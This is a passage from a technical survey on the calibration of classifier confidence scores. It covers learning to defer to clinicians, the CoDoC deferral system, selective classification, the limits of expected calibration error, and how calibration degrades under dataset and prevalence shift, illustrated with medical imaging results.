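The system should keep the lesions it is less confident about and pass the ones it is more confident about to doctors. A single threshold of 0.9 would do the opposite in both rows, even if the system's confidence were perfectly calibrated.

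Madras and colleagues built this into training. For each case i, let sᵢ be 1 if the system defers and 0 if it answers. Training then minimises the loss of the whole system:

Σᵢ [(1 − sᵢ) × (loss from the system's answer) + sᵢ × (loss from the doctor's answer)]

Standard methods for training a reject option have the same form but use a fixed penalty instead of the doctor's loss. Madras and colleagues proved that the two approaches are equivalent when the doctor's loss is the same on every case and the developer adds a suitable fixed penalty for each deferral. Rejecting cases based on confidence alone is therefore right only when the doctor is equally good at all of them.

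Madras and colleagues described two ways to decide which cases to pass to a doctor. One sets two thresholds on an existing model's score and defers when the score falls between them. The other trains a network to decide from the case itself, so it can treat two patients with the same score differently if doctors tend to do well with one and badly with the other. Either way, the developer needs records of what doctors decided on cases where the true answer is known. They suggested pooling decisions from many people, arguing that people's errors follow common patterns.

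They also pointed out that if a doctor's decisions are biased against some group of patients, a less biased system should defer less often for that group. In their experiments, learning to defer made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both, even with an inconsistent or biased decision-maker. They simulated the decision-makers because real decision data were hard to obtain and evaluate. The results show that the method can exploit a decision-maker's known strengths and weaknesses, but not that real doctors' errors are regular enough for a system to learn.

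### Estimating how often the doctor is right

A system that learns to defer has two probabilities to get right: its own chance of being correct and the doctor's. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, examined the second. They studied a method that Mozannar and Sontag had published in 2020, which adds an output for "defer" to the network's list of classes and puts all of them through one softmax. In theory, if the doctor is right with probability a, a perfectly trained network gives the "defer" output the value d = a / (1 + a). Anyone who knows d can then recover the doctor's accuracy:

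a = d / (1 − d).

A doctor who is always right gives d = 0.5. But the softmax can produce any value of d between 0 and 1, and if it produces 0.6, the doctor's estimated chance of being right is 1.5, which is impossible.

Verma and Nalisnick showed that this happens in practice. They simulated an expert on the CIFAR-10 photographs who was right 75% of the time on five of the classes and 20% of the time on the other five. The older method's estimate was above 1 for 3,940 of the 10,000 test photographs. After they capped those values at 1, the estimates had an ECE of 7.58%. Their own method gives each class a separate yes-or-no output, plus one for whether the expert will be right, which always lies between 0 and 1. Its ECE was 3.01%. They reported that its accuracy was similar to or better than the older method's on several tasks, including the diagnosis of skin lesions.

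In the deferral rule, an error in the doctor's estimated accuracy shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the system estimates a doctor's accuracy at 99% when it is really 90%, it uses a threshold of 0.97 instead of 0.88. It then passes a case with a calibrated confidence of 0.95 to the doctor, for an expected loss of 6, compared with 2.5 if it had kept the case.

Better training has limits here, because doctors may know things that the system does not. In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) proved that the part of the system that chooses whether the human or the AI decides must be calibrated finely enough to find the cases where each is better. They showed that this calibration must be finer when the human is more expert, and that it becomes impossible when the human relies on information the system cannot observe, such as what a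 doctor has learned from knowing a patient for years.

Suppose doctors are right about 98% of the patients they know well and 70% of those they don't, and half the patients belong to each group. The scans don't show which patients the doctors know, so the best available estimate of the doctors' accuracy is 84% for everyone, and that estimate is perfectly calibrated. If the system is right 90% of the time in both groups and there is no penalty for sending a case to a doctor, it will keep every case and get 10% of them wrong. Sending only the familiar patients to their doctors would have cut the error rate to 6%.

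### CoDoC

Training the diagnostic network and the deferral decision together is often impractical, because a hospital may be unable to alter the software it buys, for regulatory or commercial reasons. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, a study that Google researchers led and *Nature Medicine* published in 2023, offered a way around this. Their system, CoDoC, is a small additional model that receives only the confidence score of an existing diagnostic system. It works as follows:

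1. The developer collects a set of past cases, each with the diagnostic system's score, the clinicians' recorded opinion and the true diagnosis from a biopsy or laboratory test.
2. CoDoC estimates, for each score, whether the clinicians or the diagnostic system have the advantage, given the developer's chosen balance between missed disease and false alarms.
3. For a new patient, it uses the diagnostic system's answer if the system has the advantage at that score, and otherwise leaves the case to the clinicians.

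The second step smooths the data, so that each estimate also draws on cases with nearby scores. Smoothing matters because positive cases are rare. In the British breast-screening data, the set used to fit CoDoC contained 12,169 cases but only 243 cancers. With so few cancers, many pairs of thresholds can perform equally well on past cases but differently on new ones.

CoDoC can work with uncalibrated confidence scores. If a score of 0.6 corresponded to a 10% chance of cancer, CoDoC would learn from past cases whether to pass patients with that score to a doctor. But the score must correspond to the same chance of cancer in later patients, much as temperature scaling requires validation data that resembles future cases.

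Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. The table shows sensitivity, the share of cancers detected, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the method cleared. In British screening, two readers interpret each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
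|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Diagnostic system alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to find more cancers | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| CoDoC with first reader, set to reduce false alarms | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| Two readers with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC with two readers, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

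CoDoC with the first reader detected about 32 more of the 414 cancers than the diagnostic system alone, but it also raised more false alarms. Compared with the full British procedure, the last version in the table reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction closer to 20%, which would still be a large gain for a screening programme.

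They repeated the test with another developer's diagnostic system on 7,074 American breast examinations. CoDoC matched the clinicians' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%. The sensitivity figure is much less certain than the specificity figure because the test set contained only about 30 cancers, so each one changes sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

Dvijotham and colleagues applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that read chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For three of them, it cut false positives by 5% to 15% while detecting as many cases. For the other two, they showed that no deferral strategy based on the score could have improved results significantly. Deferring based on a score helps only if the clinicians do better than the system at some scores and worse at others. A hospital can't learn this from the ECE, which doesn't measure the clinicians'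 performance.

All of these results use opinions that clinicians had already recorded. Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical when it announced the study. In a working clinic, doctors would know that a system had passed them a case as doubtful, and might read the image more carefully or more suspiciously than they would in a routine batch.

### How people use a confidence they can see

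Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024), in *AI, Meet Human*, distinguish systems that abstain, where either the machine or a person decides each case, from human oversight, where a person sees the machine's answer and can overrule it. CoDoC abstains, and the clinicians who receive a case don't see the diagnostic system's opinion. Gal's expert, who reads every scan alongside a cancer detector's suggestion, is an overseer. How much calibration helps an overseer depends on how they use the machine's confidence score.

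Doctors can give a machine's answer too much weight. Verma and Nalisnick hoped that calibrated probabilities would help prevent this. They cite a 2020 study by Tschandl and colleagues, which found that AI systems can mislead physicians into wrong diagnoses even when the physicians were confident at first. A confidence of 55% beside a wrong diagnosis might persuade a doctor to keep to her own view, if she pays attention to it and has a sense of how much weight to give it.

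The user studies that Nalisnick and colleagues review give this hope little support. In one, by Vodrahalli and colleagues, people tended to perform better when the displayed confidence was skewed towards overconfidence or underconfidence than when it was calibrated. In another, by Cao and colleagues, confidence scores helped people, but calibrated scores helped no more than uncalibrated ones. In a third, by Bansal and colleagues, improving the AI model made the human and the model together perform worse. Nalisnick and colleagues present these as studies of people who use AI advice, not of doctors in particular. Doctors have training and responsibilities that other users lack, so the results may not apply in a clinic, but they show that better-calibrated confidence scores don't guarantee better decisions.

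Corvelo Benz and Gomez-Rodriguez offered an explanation, which again depends on the human knowing something the system does not. Suppose a system gives each of 200 skin lesions a 70% chance of being malignant, and 140 of them are, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. Doctors who have examined the patients are suspicious of 100 of the lesions, 90 of which are malignant, and unworried about the other 100, 50 of which are malignant. The right figure is therefore 90% for the first group and 50% for the second. A suspicious doctor who accepts the 70% figure becomes less sure than she should be, and an unworried one may become too alarmed.

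Their remedy is to calibrate the system separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence, so that it would display 90% to the suspicious doctor and 50% to the unworried one. The system would have to ask how confident the doctor is before showing its own confidence, and Nalisnick and colleagues note that people are typically not good at stating their confidence in a calibrated way.

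## 2017 onward: Whether calibrated confidence finds errors on familiar data

A hospital that refers low-confidence scans to a doctor relies on the wrong diagnoses being among them. A low calibration error doesn't ensure this, even when new patients closely resemble those on whom the developer measured it. The extreme case is the system from the first section that is right 72% of the time and always reports 0.72. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but its confidence is the same for errors and correct answers, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

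Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, compared two imaginary systems that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. The last column gives the AUROC, which measures ranking.

| System | Accuracy | Confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | Always 0.95 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 40% | 0.6 when right, 0.4 when wrong | 0.4 | 1 |

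A has a perfect ECE and B a very poor one, yet an investor who acts only on B's answers at 0.6 confidence will never act on a wrong prediction. An investor who follows A will get advice about every share but will be wrong 5% of the time, with no warning.

The two measures disagree because calibration only requires confidence to match average accuracy among cases given the same confidence, while error detection depends on how well confidence ranks individual cases. A system whose confidence equalled each case's own probability of being answered correctly would be calibrated and would also rank the cases as well as any score could.

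### What temperature scaling does to the order

Temperature scaling, the usual correction for overconfidence, mostly changes the size of the confidence values. With two classes, a network's confidence depends only on the gap d between its two raw scores and on the temperature T:

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)).

Whatever T is, the case with the larger gap has the higher confidence, so changing T never changes the order of the cases. Recalibrating Leibig and colleagues' two-class networks would therefore not have changed their referrals. Weiss and Tonella (2021) make the point more generally in *Fail-Safe Execution of Deep Learning based Systems through Uncertainty Monitoring*. They discuss a "supervisor", a component that monitors a network's uncertainty and triggers a fallback, such as stopping a car at the side of the road. Any rescaling that keeps the scores in order leaves the supervisor's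 performance unchanged, as long as the developer moves the threshold to match.

With three or more classes the order can change, because confidence then depends on all the raw scores.

| Photograph | Raw scores | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Second | 2, 0, 0 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

The classifier is less confident about the first photograph at T = 1 and about the second at T = 2. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes temperature scaling as preserving the order of the classes. Scaling does preserve that order within each photograph, but it can change how photographs rank by confidence, as it does here.

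Researchers disagree about how much this reordering helps. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that temperature scaling made errors slightly harder to detect. Even when they chose the temperature on the test set, the gain was negligible. Galil and colleagues found that temperature scaling improved AUROC, often by a lot, for most of the ImageNet classifiers they examined. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, mostly agreed with Zhu's group. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking, and they concluded that a method has to reorder the answers to help much. The number of classes may explain some of the disagreement, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes leave much more room for reordering than CIFAR-10's 10.

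### Choosing which cases to answer

A classifier with a reject option is also called a selective classifier. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) evaluated such classifiers by their coverage, the share of cases they answer, and their selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the confidence threshold lowers coverage, and it also lowers the risk if confidence is generally higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. The risk-coverage curve plots the risk at every level of coverage.

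Of the 100 answers in the first section, 60 had a confidence of 0.9 (48 right) and 40 had a confidence of 0.6 (24 right). At full coverage, the risk is 28%. If the system answers only the 60 cases at 0.9, coverage is 60% and the risk is 20%. With a perfect ranking, it could answer 72 cases without error.

Geifman and El-Yaniv then designed a procedure that sets the threshold so as to guarantee a chosen error rate.

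1. The user picks a target error rate and a small probability δ that the guarantee may fail. Geifman and El-Yaniv used 0.001.
2. The procedure sorts a set of labelled cases by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle.
3. It counts the errors above the threshold and calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, with an allowance for the number of thresholds it will try.
4. If the bound is below the target, it lowers the threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise it raises the threshold. It repeats this until it has narrowed the choice to a single case.

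With 5,000 labelled cases, the procedure tries 13 thresholds. If 1,000 answers lie above a threshold and all of them are right, the upper bound on the error rate is still about 0.94%, so the procedure could guarantee an error rate of at most 1% but not 0.5%. The table gives some results for VGG-16, an image network, on test images the procedure had not used.

| Images | Target error rate | Coverage | Error rate on the answered images |
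|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2% | 21.3% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 44.5% | 4.1% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 23.2% | 1.3% |
| ImageNet | 5% | 42.8% | 4.5% |

None of this requires calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv wrote that an ideal score need only provide a coherent ranking, so they used the softmax output even though it had been criticized as a probability. They also tried Gal's dropout method, which performed almost identically on the CIFAR images. On ImageNet, at 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with softmax and more than 20% with dropout. Leibig and colleagues had found the opposite on retinal images, so neither score is reliably better.

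When few errors are allowed, how well a model's confidence ranks its answers can matter more than its accuracy. Galil and colleagues compared two ImageNet networks, EfficientNet-V2-XL and the less accurate ViT-B/32-SAM. No confidence threshold gets EfficientNet-V2-XL above 95% accuracy on the images it answers, because too many of its errors are among its most confident answers. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% whenever it answers fewer than half of the images.

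The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases and future cases come independently from the same distribution. Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced their method with the example of an autopilot that notices it doesn't know how to respond and alerts the driver. The situations that most confuse an autopilot are likely to be missing from the labelled cases, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. Even on familiar data, the guarantee limits only the average error rate over all the answers the system gives.

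### Training for calibration can hide errors

Zhu and colleagues tested whether calibrated confidence helps to detect a classifier's errors, which is the ability needed in the familiar examples of cars and doctors. They trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, three times each, and a ResNet on ImageNet. They compared ordinary training with five techniques that earlier researchers had found to improve calibration. Mixup, one of the five, trains the network on blends of two images and of their labels. Label smoothing, another, trains it to be slightly less than certain about every example. The table gives the results for a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, with AUROC as a percentage.

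| Training | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.14% | 90.8 |
| Mixup | 2.97% | 86.9 |
| Focal loss, which puts less weight on easy examples | 1.60% | 90.7 |
| Zhu and colleagues' own method | 0.50% | 93.8 |

Mixup improved calibration but made errors harder to find. Focal loss cut the ECE by more than half without improving the ranking. Label smoothing lowered the AUROC the most, to 81.9.

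Zhu and colleagues explained that these techniques lower the confidence of every answer, including the right ones. This brings average confidence closer to accuracy, which lowers the ECE, but it also narrows the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers. Error detection works best when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, whereas the best ECE requires a particular mixture of right and wrong answers at each confidence level.

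The harm was less consistent on CIFAR-100. Mixup slightly improved (lowered) the area under the risk-coverage curve for three of the four networks. This may be because the area depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking. The abstract's claim that most calibration methods are "useless or harmful" for detecting errors is therefore a bit strong, but the results show that a lower ECE is poor evidence of better error detection.

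Calibration and ranking can also improve together, as the last row of the table shows. Zhu and colleagues' method averages the network's weights over the late stages of training and looks for weights at which small changes do little harm. Galil and colleagues examined 523 ImageNet classifiers and found that distillation, in which a network learns from another network's outputs, also usually improved both. An earlier version of their study, *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022), found that networks with better ranking tended to have a lower ECE, with a correlation of −0.5. Within one family of 28 networks called XCiT, however, the correlation was 0.76, meaning that networks with better ranking were generally worse calibrated, so a developer would have to measure both.

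A follow-up study, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), found the same problem with many methods for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Training a network to detect unfamiliar objects can therefore make its errors on familiar data harder to identify.

### Confident errors in calibrated classifiers

Calibrated classifiers can also have weaknesses that their confidence gives no hint of. Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, searched for them in classifiers that they had already corrected with temperature scaling. They counted errors against what the confidence implied. Twenty answers at 0.9, for example, should include about two errors, so finding two would be unremarkable and finding eight would reveal a weakness. Their measure divides the number of errors found by the number expected:

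errors found / Σ (1 − confidence).

If a classifier is calibrated, answers chosen at random should score about 1.

Bennette and colleagues created three classifiers with different faults. The first distinguished cats from dogs but was trained without any black cats. The second identified the sex of people in photographs and was trained on colour images but tested only on greyscale ones. The third separated shoes from other footwear and was trained for too long. Each search examined 50 answers with confidence above 0.65 and was repeated 1,000 times on random sets of 2,000 images.

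To search for errors, a program looked for the smallest change to each image's pixels that would alter the classifier's answer, and compared it with the change usually needed to alter answers of similar confidence. A person then checked the images, starting with those that needed unusually small changes.

On the cats and dogs, the first 20 answers contained about four times as many errors as the classifier's confidence implied, and the first 50 contained more than twice as many. Random selection found almost exactly the expected number of errors, and the reliability diagram showed very little overconfidence. Most of the errors shown were dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds. All the cats in the classifier's training data were light-coloured, and it had apparently learnt to associate light colours with cats.

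The experiment doesn't show how common such weaknesses are, since Bennette and colleagues created this one by removing black cats from the training data. The test images still included black cats, so the cat and dog data weren't completely familiar. In the greyscale test, the confidence was already so wrong that choosing images at random found nearly twice as many errors as expected. But the cat and dog classifier passed the usual check on its test images even though it was much less reliable on an identifiable subset of them.

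### Groups that cancel out and errors that hardly count

The errors on light-furred dogs went unnoticed because calibration is averaged over all predictions with the same confidence. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier gives 1,000 diagnoses at a confidence of 0.9.

| Patients | Diagnoses | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 800 | 752 | 94% |
| Darker skin | 200 | 148 | 74% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

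Although the classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, patients with darker skin have a 26% chance of a wrong diagnosis where its confidence implies 10%. They are a fifth of the patients but receive more than half of the wrong diagnoses. Rescaling the classifier's confidence with a single temperature can't correct this.

Dabah and Tirer measured a similar cancellation in the lists of classes that conformal prediction returns. The lists were meant to include the correct class 90% of the time, and across all ImageNet images the actual rate was within 0.1 percentage points of that target. In the 5% of classes furthest from the target, one common version of the method was off by an average of about 25 points for a DenseNet, and temperature scaling didn't reduce the gap.

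ECE is also insensitive to rare errors, even serious ones. If a system gives 1,000 diagnoses at 0.99 confidence and 10 are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated. The 10 errors could all be harmless moles mistaken for other harmless moles, or all be missed melanomas, and the ECE would be zero in both cases. Errors that do worsen calibration still have little effect on ECE when they are few. With the confidence values and bins fixed, changing one right answer out of n to a wrong one changes the ECE by at most 1/n. Ten extra missed melanomas among 10,000 diagnoses can therefore raise it by at most 0.001, which is less than the differences caused by the choice of bins.

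### A figure that is usually too low

Gaps of opposite sign can also cancel within a bin, as in the example from the first section, which makes the binned error smaller than the true calibration error. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that the binned error is never larger than the true error, and that for any choice of bins there are cases where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

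To test how much this matters in practice, they took a VGG-16 network with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet, recalibrated it on 20,000 images and measured its calibration error on another 25,000. With 15 bins, the number Guo and colleagues used, the error appeared to be about 0.02. Finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Their main measure squares the gaps before averaging them, but they found the same pattern with ECE. No number of bins gives the true error for a system whose confidence can take any value, so a developer who reports an ECE of 2% after temperature scaling may not know how far off the confidence is.

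Noise from sparsely filled bins, which Minderer and colleagues noted, raises the measured error, so the expected calibration error (ECE) from a small test set can be too high as well as too low.

Kumar and colleagues proposed a remedy that makes the calibration error measurable. They fit a smooth correction, as in temperature scaling, then sort the corrected confidences into bins of equal size and replace each confidence with its bin's average. The system then uses only a limited number of confidence values, say 100, and a developer can check each against labelled cases. In their experiments, calibration error was 35% lower than with histogram binning on CIFAR-10 and five times lower on ImageNet. Answers in the same bin now have the same confidence and can't be ranked against each other, but this loss is small when there are many bins.

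### When the size of the number matters

A ranking is not enough when a developer can state the costs of a mistake and of a refusal, although these results might suggest working on ranking and forgetting about calibration. Geifman and El-Yaniv come close to recommending this. They prefer to set a target error rate because those costs are often hard to state, for instance when an autopilot disengages.

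In the clinic example, a wrong diagnosis is 50 times as bad as a review by a doctor who never errs, so the clinic should refer any case with less than a 98% chance of being right. A procedure that guarantees an error rate of at most 2% could accept 1,000 diagnoses, of which 900 have a 99.5% chance of being right and 100 have an 85% chance. The average error rate is 1.95%, so the guarantee holds. But if each review counts as a loss of 1, keeping the 100 weaker diagnoses has an expected loss of 100 × 0.15 × 50 = 750, while having a doctor review them has a loss of 100. The clinic needs to know how likely each kind of case is to be wrong, which the average doesn't show. The developer could find out by checking how often past answers with each score were right, which is a form of calibration.

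Calibration matters most near the decision threshold. *Calibrating Where It Matters* (2024) tested a version of temperature scaling that picks the temperature for a chosen range of probabilities, using classifiers that separate malignant skin lesions from benign ones. For one network, the ECE below 0.5 fell from 0.0080 with ordinary temperature scaling to 0.0058, while the ECE above 0.5 rose from 0.0135 to 0.0287. That trade-off suits a clinic that refers patients at a low probability of cancer, because its threshold is below 0.5.

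A developer can plan around a system with both properties. Suppose three systems give the same answers to 10,000 cases, and those answers are right 99% of the time on 7,000 cases, 90% on 2,000 and 60% on 1,000. The systems differ in their confidence, and each refers a case to the doctor when its confidence is below 0.98. Each review adds 1 to a system's penalty, and each wrong answer adds 50.

| Confidence for the three kinds of case | Cases referred | Errors expected in the rest | Actual errors in the rest | Total cost |
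|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.90, 0.60 (calibrated, good ranking) | 3,000 | 70 | 70 | 6,500 |
| 0.999, 0.99, 0.70 (overconfident, same ranking) | 1,000 | 27 | 270 | 14,500 |
| 0.933 for every case (calibrated, no ranking) | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |

The overconfident system leaves ten times as many errors as its confidence implies, and with the constant one, the doctor has to review everything. Only the first system lets the hospital predict that it will need about 3,000 reviews and that about 70 errors will get through.

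That forecast covers the total number of errors on cases like those in the test set. It doesn't identify the 70 errors or limit how many of them fall on one group of patients. To promise anything about one group, the developer would need many labelled cases from it. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence takes about 300 answers without a mistake.

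## 2019 onward: What happens to calibration when the data change

The forecast of 70 missed errors in 10,000 cases holds only while new patients resemble those in the test set. A change in how common a disease is can make the model poorly calibrated, even if each scan looks like those in the test set. Amodei's group described the risk of changing data in 2016, and Guo and colleagues set it aside in 2017 by assuming that all their data came from one distribution. In 2019 a group of researchers, most of them at Google, measured how well models stay calibrated when the data change.

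### The same score in two clinics

Suppose a developer trains and calibrates a classifier on patients half of whom have a certain disease. Of the patients to whom it gives a 90% probability of disease, 90% are ill. A screening clinic, where only 5% of patients are ill, then uses the same classifier without changing it. The disease looks the same in both places, so ill patients receive this score as often as before, and so do healthy ones. The score's meaning changes because the clinic has far fewer ill patients:

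odds of disease at a given score = (how many times more often ill patients get that score than healthy ones) × (odds of disease in the population).

When half the patients are ill, the odds of disease are 1 to 1, so a score that corresponds to a 90% chance of disease, or odds of 9 to 1, must be nine times as common among the ill as among the healthy. At the clinic, where 5% of patients are ill, the odds at that score are 9 × 0.05/0.95, or about 0.47, which is a probability of 32%.

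Counting patients gives the same answer. If 18% of ill patients and 2% of healthy ones get the score, then among 10,000 visitors, 500 of them ill, 90 ill patients and 190 healthy ones get it. Only 90 of the 280 patients with the score therefore have the disease, and a clinic that trusted the 90% would be wrong about two in three of them. The classifier still ranks ill patients above healthy ones exactly as well as before, so its AUROC does not reveal the problem.

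Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*. They developed networks on balanced data and tested them on sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent it. For example, with two classes, a disease probability of 90% corresponds to a gap of 2.2 between the raw scores. Temperature scaling divides this gap by a positive number, so the gap stays positive and the probability stays above 50%. The right correction subtracts 2.94, the logarithm of 19, which changes the gap to −0.74 and the probability to 32%.

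Godau and colleagues added an offset of this kind for each class and fitted it using the expected share of each class in the new setting. Calibration error then stayed close to zero, even when their estimates of those shares were slightly off. They created the class imbalance by leaving out images, so the disease looked the same before and after, which is not guaranteed in a real clinic. They also checked 53 research papers that used the same datasets and found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

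### Why one temperature cannot follow an unfamiliar input

Suppose a neural network classifies objects in camera images using two raw scores, one for each class. On a clear road, 88% of its answers are right when the scores differ by 3, and dividing the scores by a temperature of 1.5 gives the correct confidence. In fog, the scores may still differ by 3 when only 60% of those answers are right, which would require a temperature of about 7.4. Temperature scaling does not detect the fog, so it would keep using 1.5 and report 88% confidence.

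Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a stronger result in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. It applies to networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region every raw score changes at a constant rate as the input moves in a straight line. An input that keeps moving in one direction eventually stays in a single region. From then on, the gap between the top two scores grows with distance, and confidence approaches 100%. The fish classifier behaved this way. With a temperature of 2, its confidence would still approach 100%, but the input would have to move about twice as far to reach the same confidence.

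Hein and colleagues concluded that neither temperature rescaling nor a reject option can detect these inputs. The theorem needs only a mild condition, roughly that no two classes have scores with identical slopes. It does not apply directly to photographs, though, because pixel values are bounded, which limits how far an image can be from the training data. Experiments are needed to determine how badly confidence fails on realistic images.

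### The 2019 benchmark

Amodei's group had suggested testing whether a speech recogniser stays calibrated on noisy and accented recordings. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran similar tests on images, text, advertising data and bacterial DNA. They applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test photographs at five levels of intensity, making 80 altered versions of each test set. The correct labels stayed the same, so they could still compare confidence with accuracy.

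They compared seven methods, most of them already common: an ordinary network's softmax confidence, temperature scaling on ordinary validation data, Gal's dropout method, an ensemble of ten networks, and stochastic variational inference, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single one. Of the other two, one applied dropout and the other variational inference, in both cases only to a network's final layer.

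The table gives the ECE for four of the methods. Each row covers all the altered versions of one dataset. A quarter of the versions had an ECE at or below the lower quartile, and a quarter were at or above the upper quartile. Criteo contains 37 million records for predicting ad clicks. The researchers altered it by replacing some of the entries with random ones.

| Data | Quartile | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
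|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Lower | 5.7% | 2.2% | 2.1% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Upper | 28.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 11.0% |
| ImageNet | Lower | 5.7% | 3.1% | 1.7% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet | Median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | Upper | 16.4% | 12.9% | 10.9% | 5.3% |
| Criteo | Lower | 4.1% | 5.5% | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Criteo | Median | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |
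| Criteo | Upper | 13.5% | 14.9% | 11.6% | 14.1% |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs and under slight distortion, but its ECE rose sharply as the distortion grew. It still beat the uncorrected network on both sets of photographs. On the advertising data, it did worse than the uncorrected network at every quartile.

Ensembles performed best on heavily distorted photographs. The extra weights do not seem to explain this, because single networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals under medium or heavy distortion. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Dropout had a lower ECE than ensembles on the altered advertising data, however. Variational inference was the most robust method on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, though it had the lowest accuracy on ordinary ones and was hard to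 apply to larger problems.

The researchers also tested networks on inputs that belonged to none of the classes they had learned, so no answer could be right. They trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacterial DNA and tested them on a mixture of those classes and 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the answers given with at least 90% confidence were correct. For text, they trained networks on half the topics in a collection of newsgroup posts and tested them on the other half. Temperature scaling hardly raised uncertainty on the unknown topics, and only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about them. Temperature scaling did better when CIFAR-10 networks were shown pictures of house numbers, giving the most uncertain answers of all the methods.

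These results show that a low ECE on familiar data does not imply trustworthy confidence on changed data. Ovadia and colleagues wrote that better calibration on an ordinary test set "does not usually translate" into better calibration under shift. Guo and colleagues' measurements still hold, because they were made on familiar data, where the benchmark confirmed that temperature scaling works. But those measurements support their car and clinic examples much less than they seemed to.

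Ensembles also gave better uncertainty estimates under shift than other methods did on photographs and text. Even so, an ensemble's ECE was 11% or more on a quarter of the altered CIFAR-10 sets. None of the seven methods reliably met the 2016 demand that a safe system should recognise when it is likely to be wrong, but the argument for that demand does not depend on any of them working. Confidence may still be useful for detecting errors. On distorted photographs, answers above a high confidence threshold were more accurate with ensembles and dropout than with the other methods, and a clinic could use such a threshold if it did not treat the scores as exact probabilities of being correct.

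Blurring photographs by computer only approximates the changes a system meets when it is used in another country or with a new scanner. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural changes, including different scanners, hospitals, laboratory stains and places. Ensembles again improved calibration, as did starting from a large pretrained model instead of training from scratch, which the 2019 benchmark did not cover. Methods designed for shifted data were not necessarily better than simpler ones, and improving calibration on shifted data often made it worse on familiar data.

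### Chest X-rays from a second hospital

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, tested temperature scaling on images from a different hospital system than the one used to fit it. They trained two networks, a ResNet and a DenseNet, on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, to detect a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) and fluid around the lungs (pleural effusion). They fitted one temperature for each network and condition on 202 other CheXpert images, then applied it without refitting to 1,835 images from another collection, MIMIC-CXR.

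| Network and condition | Temperature | ECE before | ECE after | Confidence when wrong, before | Confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, collapsed lung | 0.805 | 2.2% | 2.8% | 83.3% | 86.4% |
| ResNet, fluid | 0.746 | 18.1% | 18.1% | 72.1% | 76.4% |
| DenseNet, collapsed lung | 0.820 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 79.1% | 81.9% |
| DenseNet, fluid | 0.764 | 10.0% | 10.5% | 70.2% | 74.1% |

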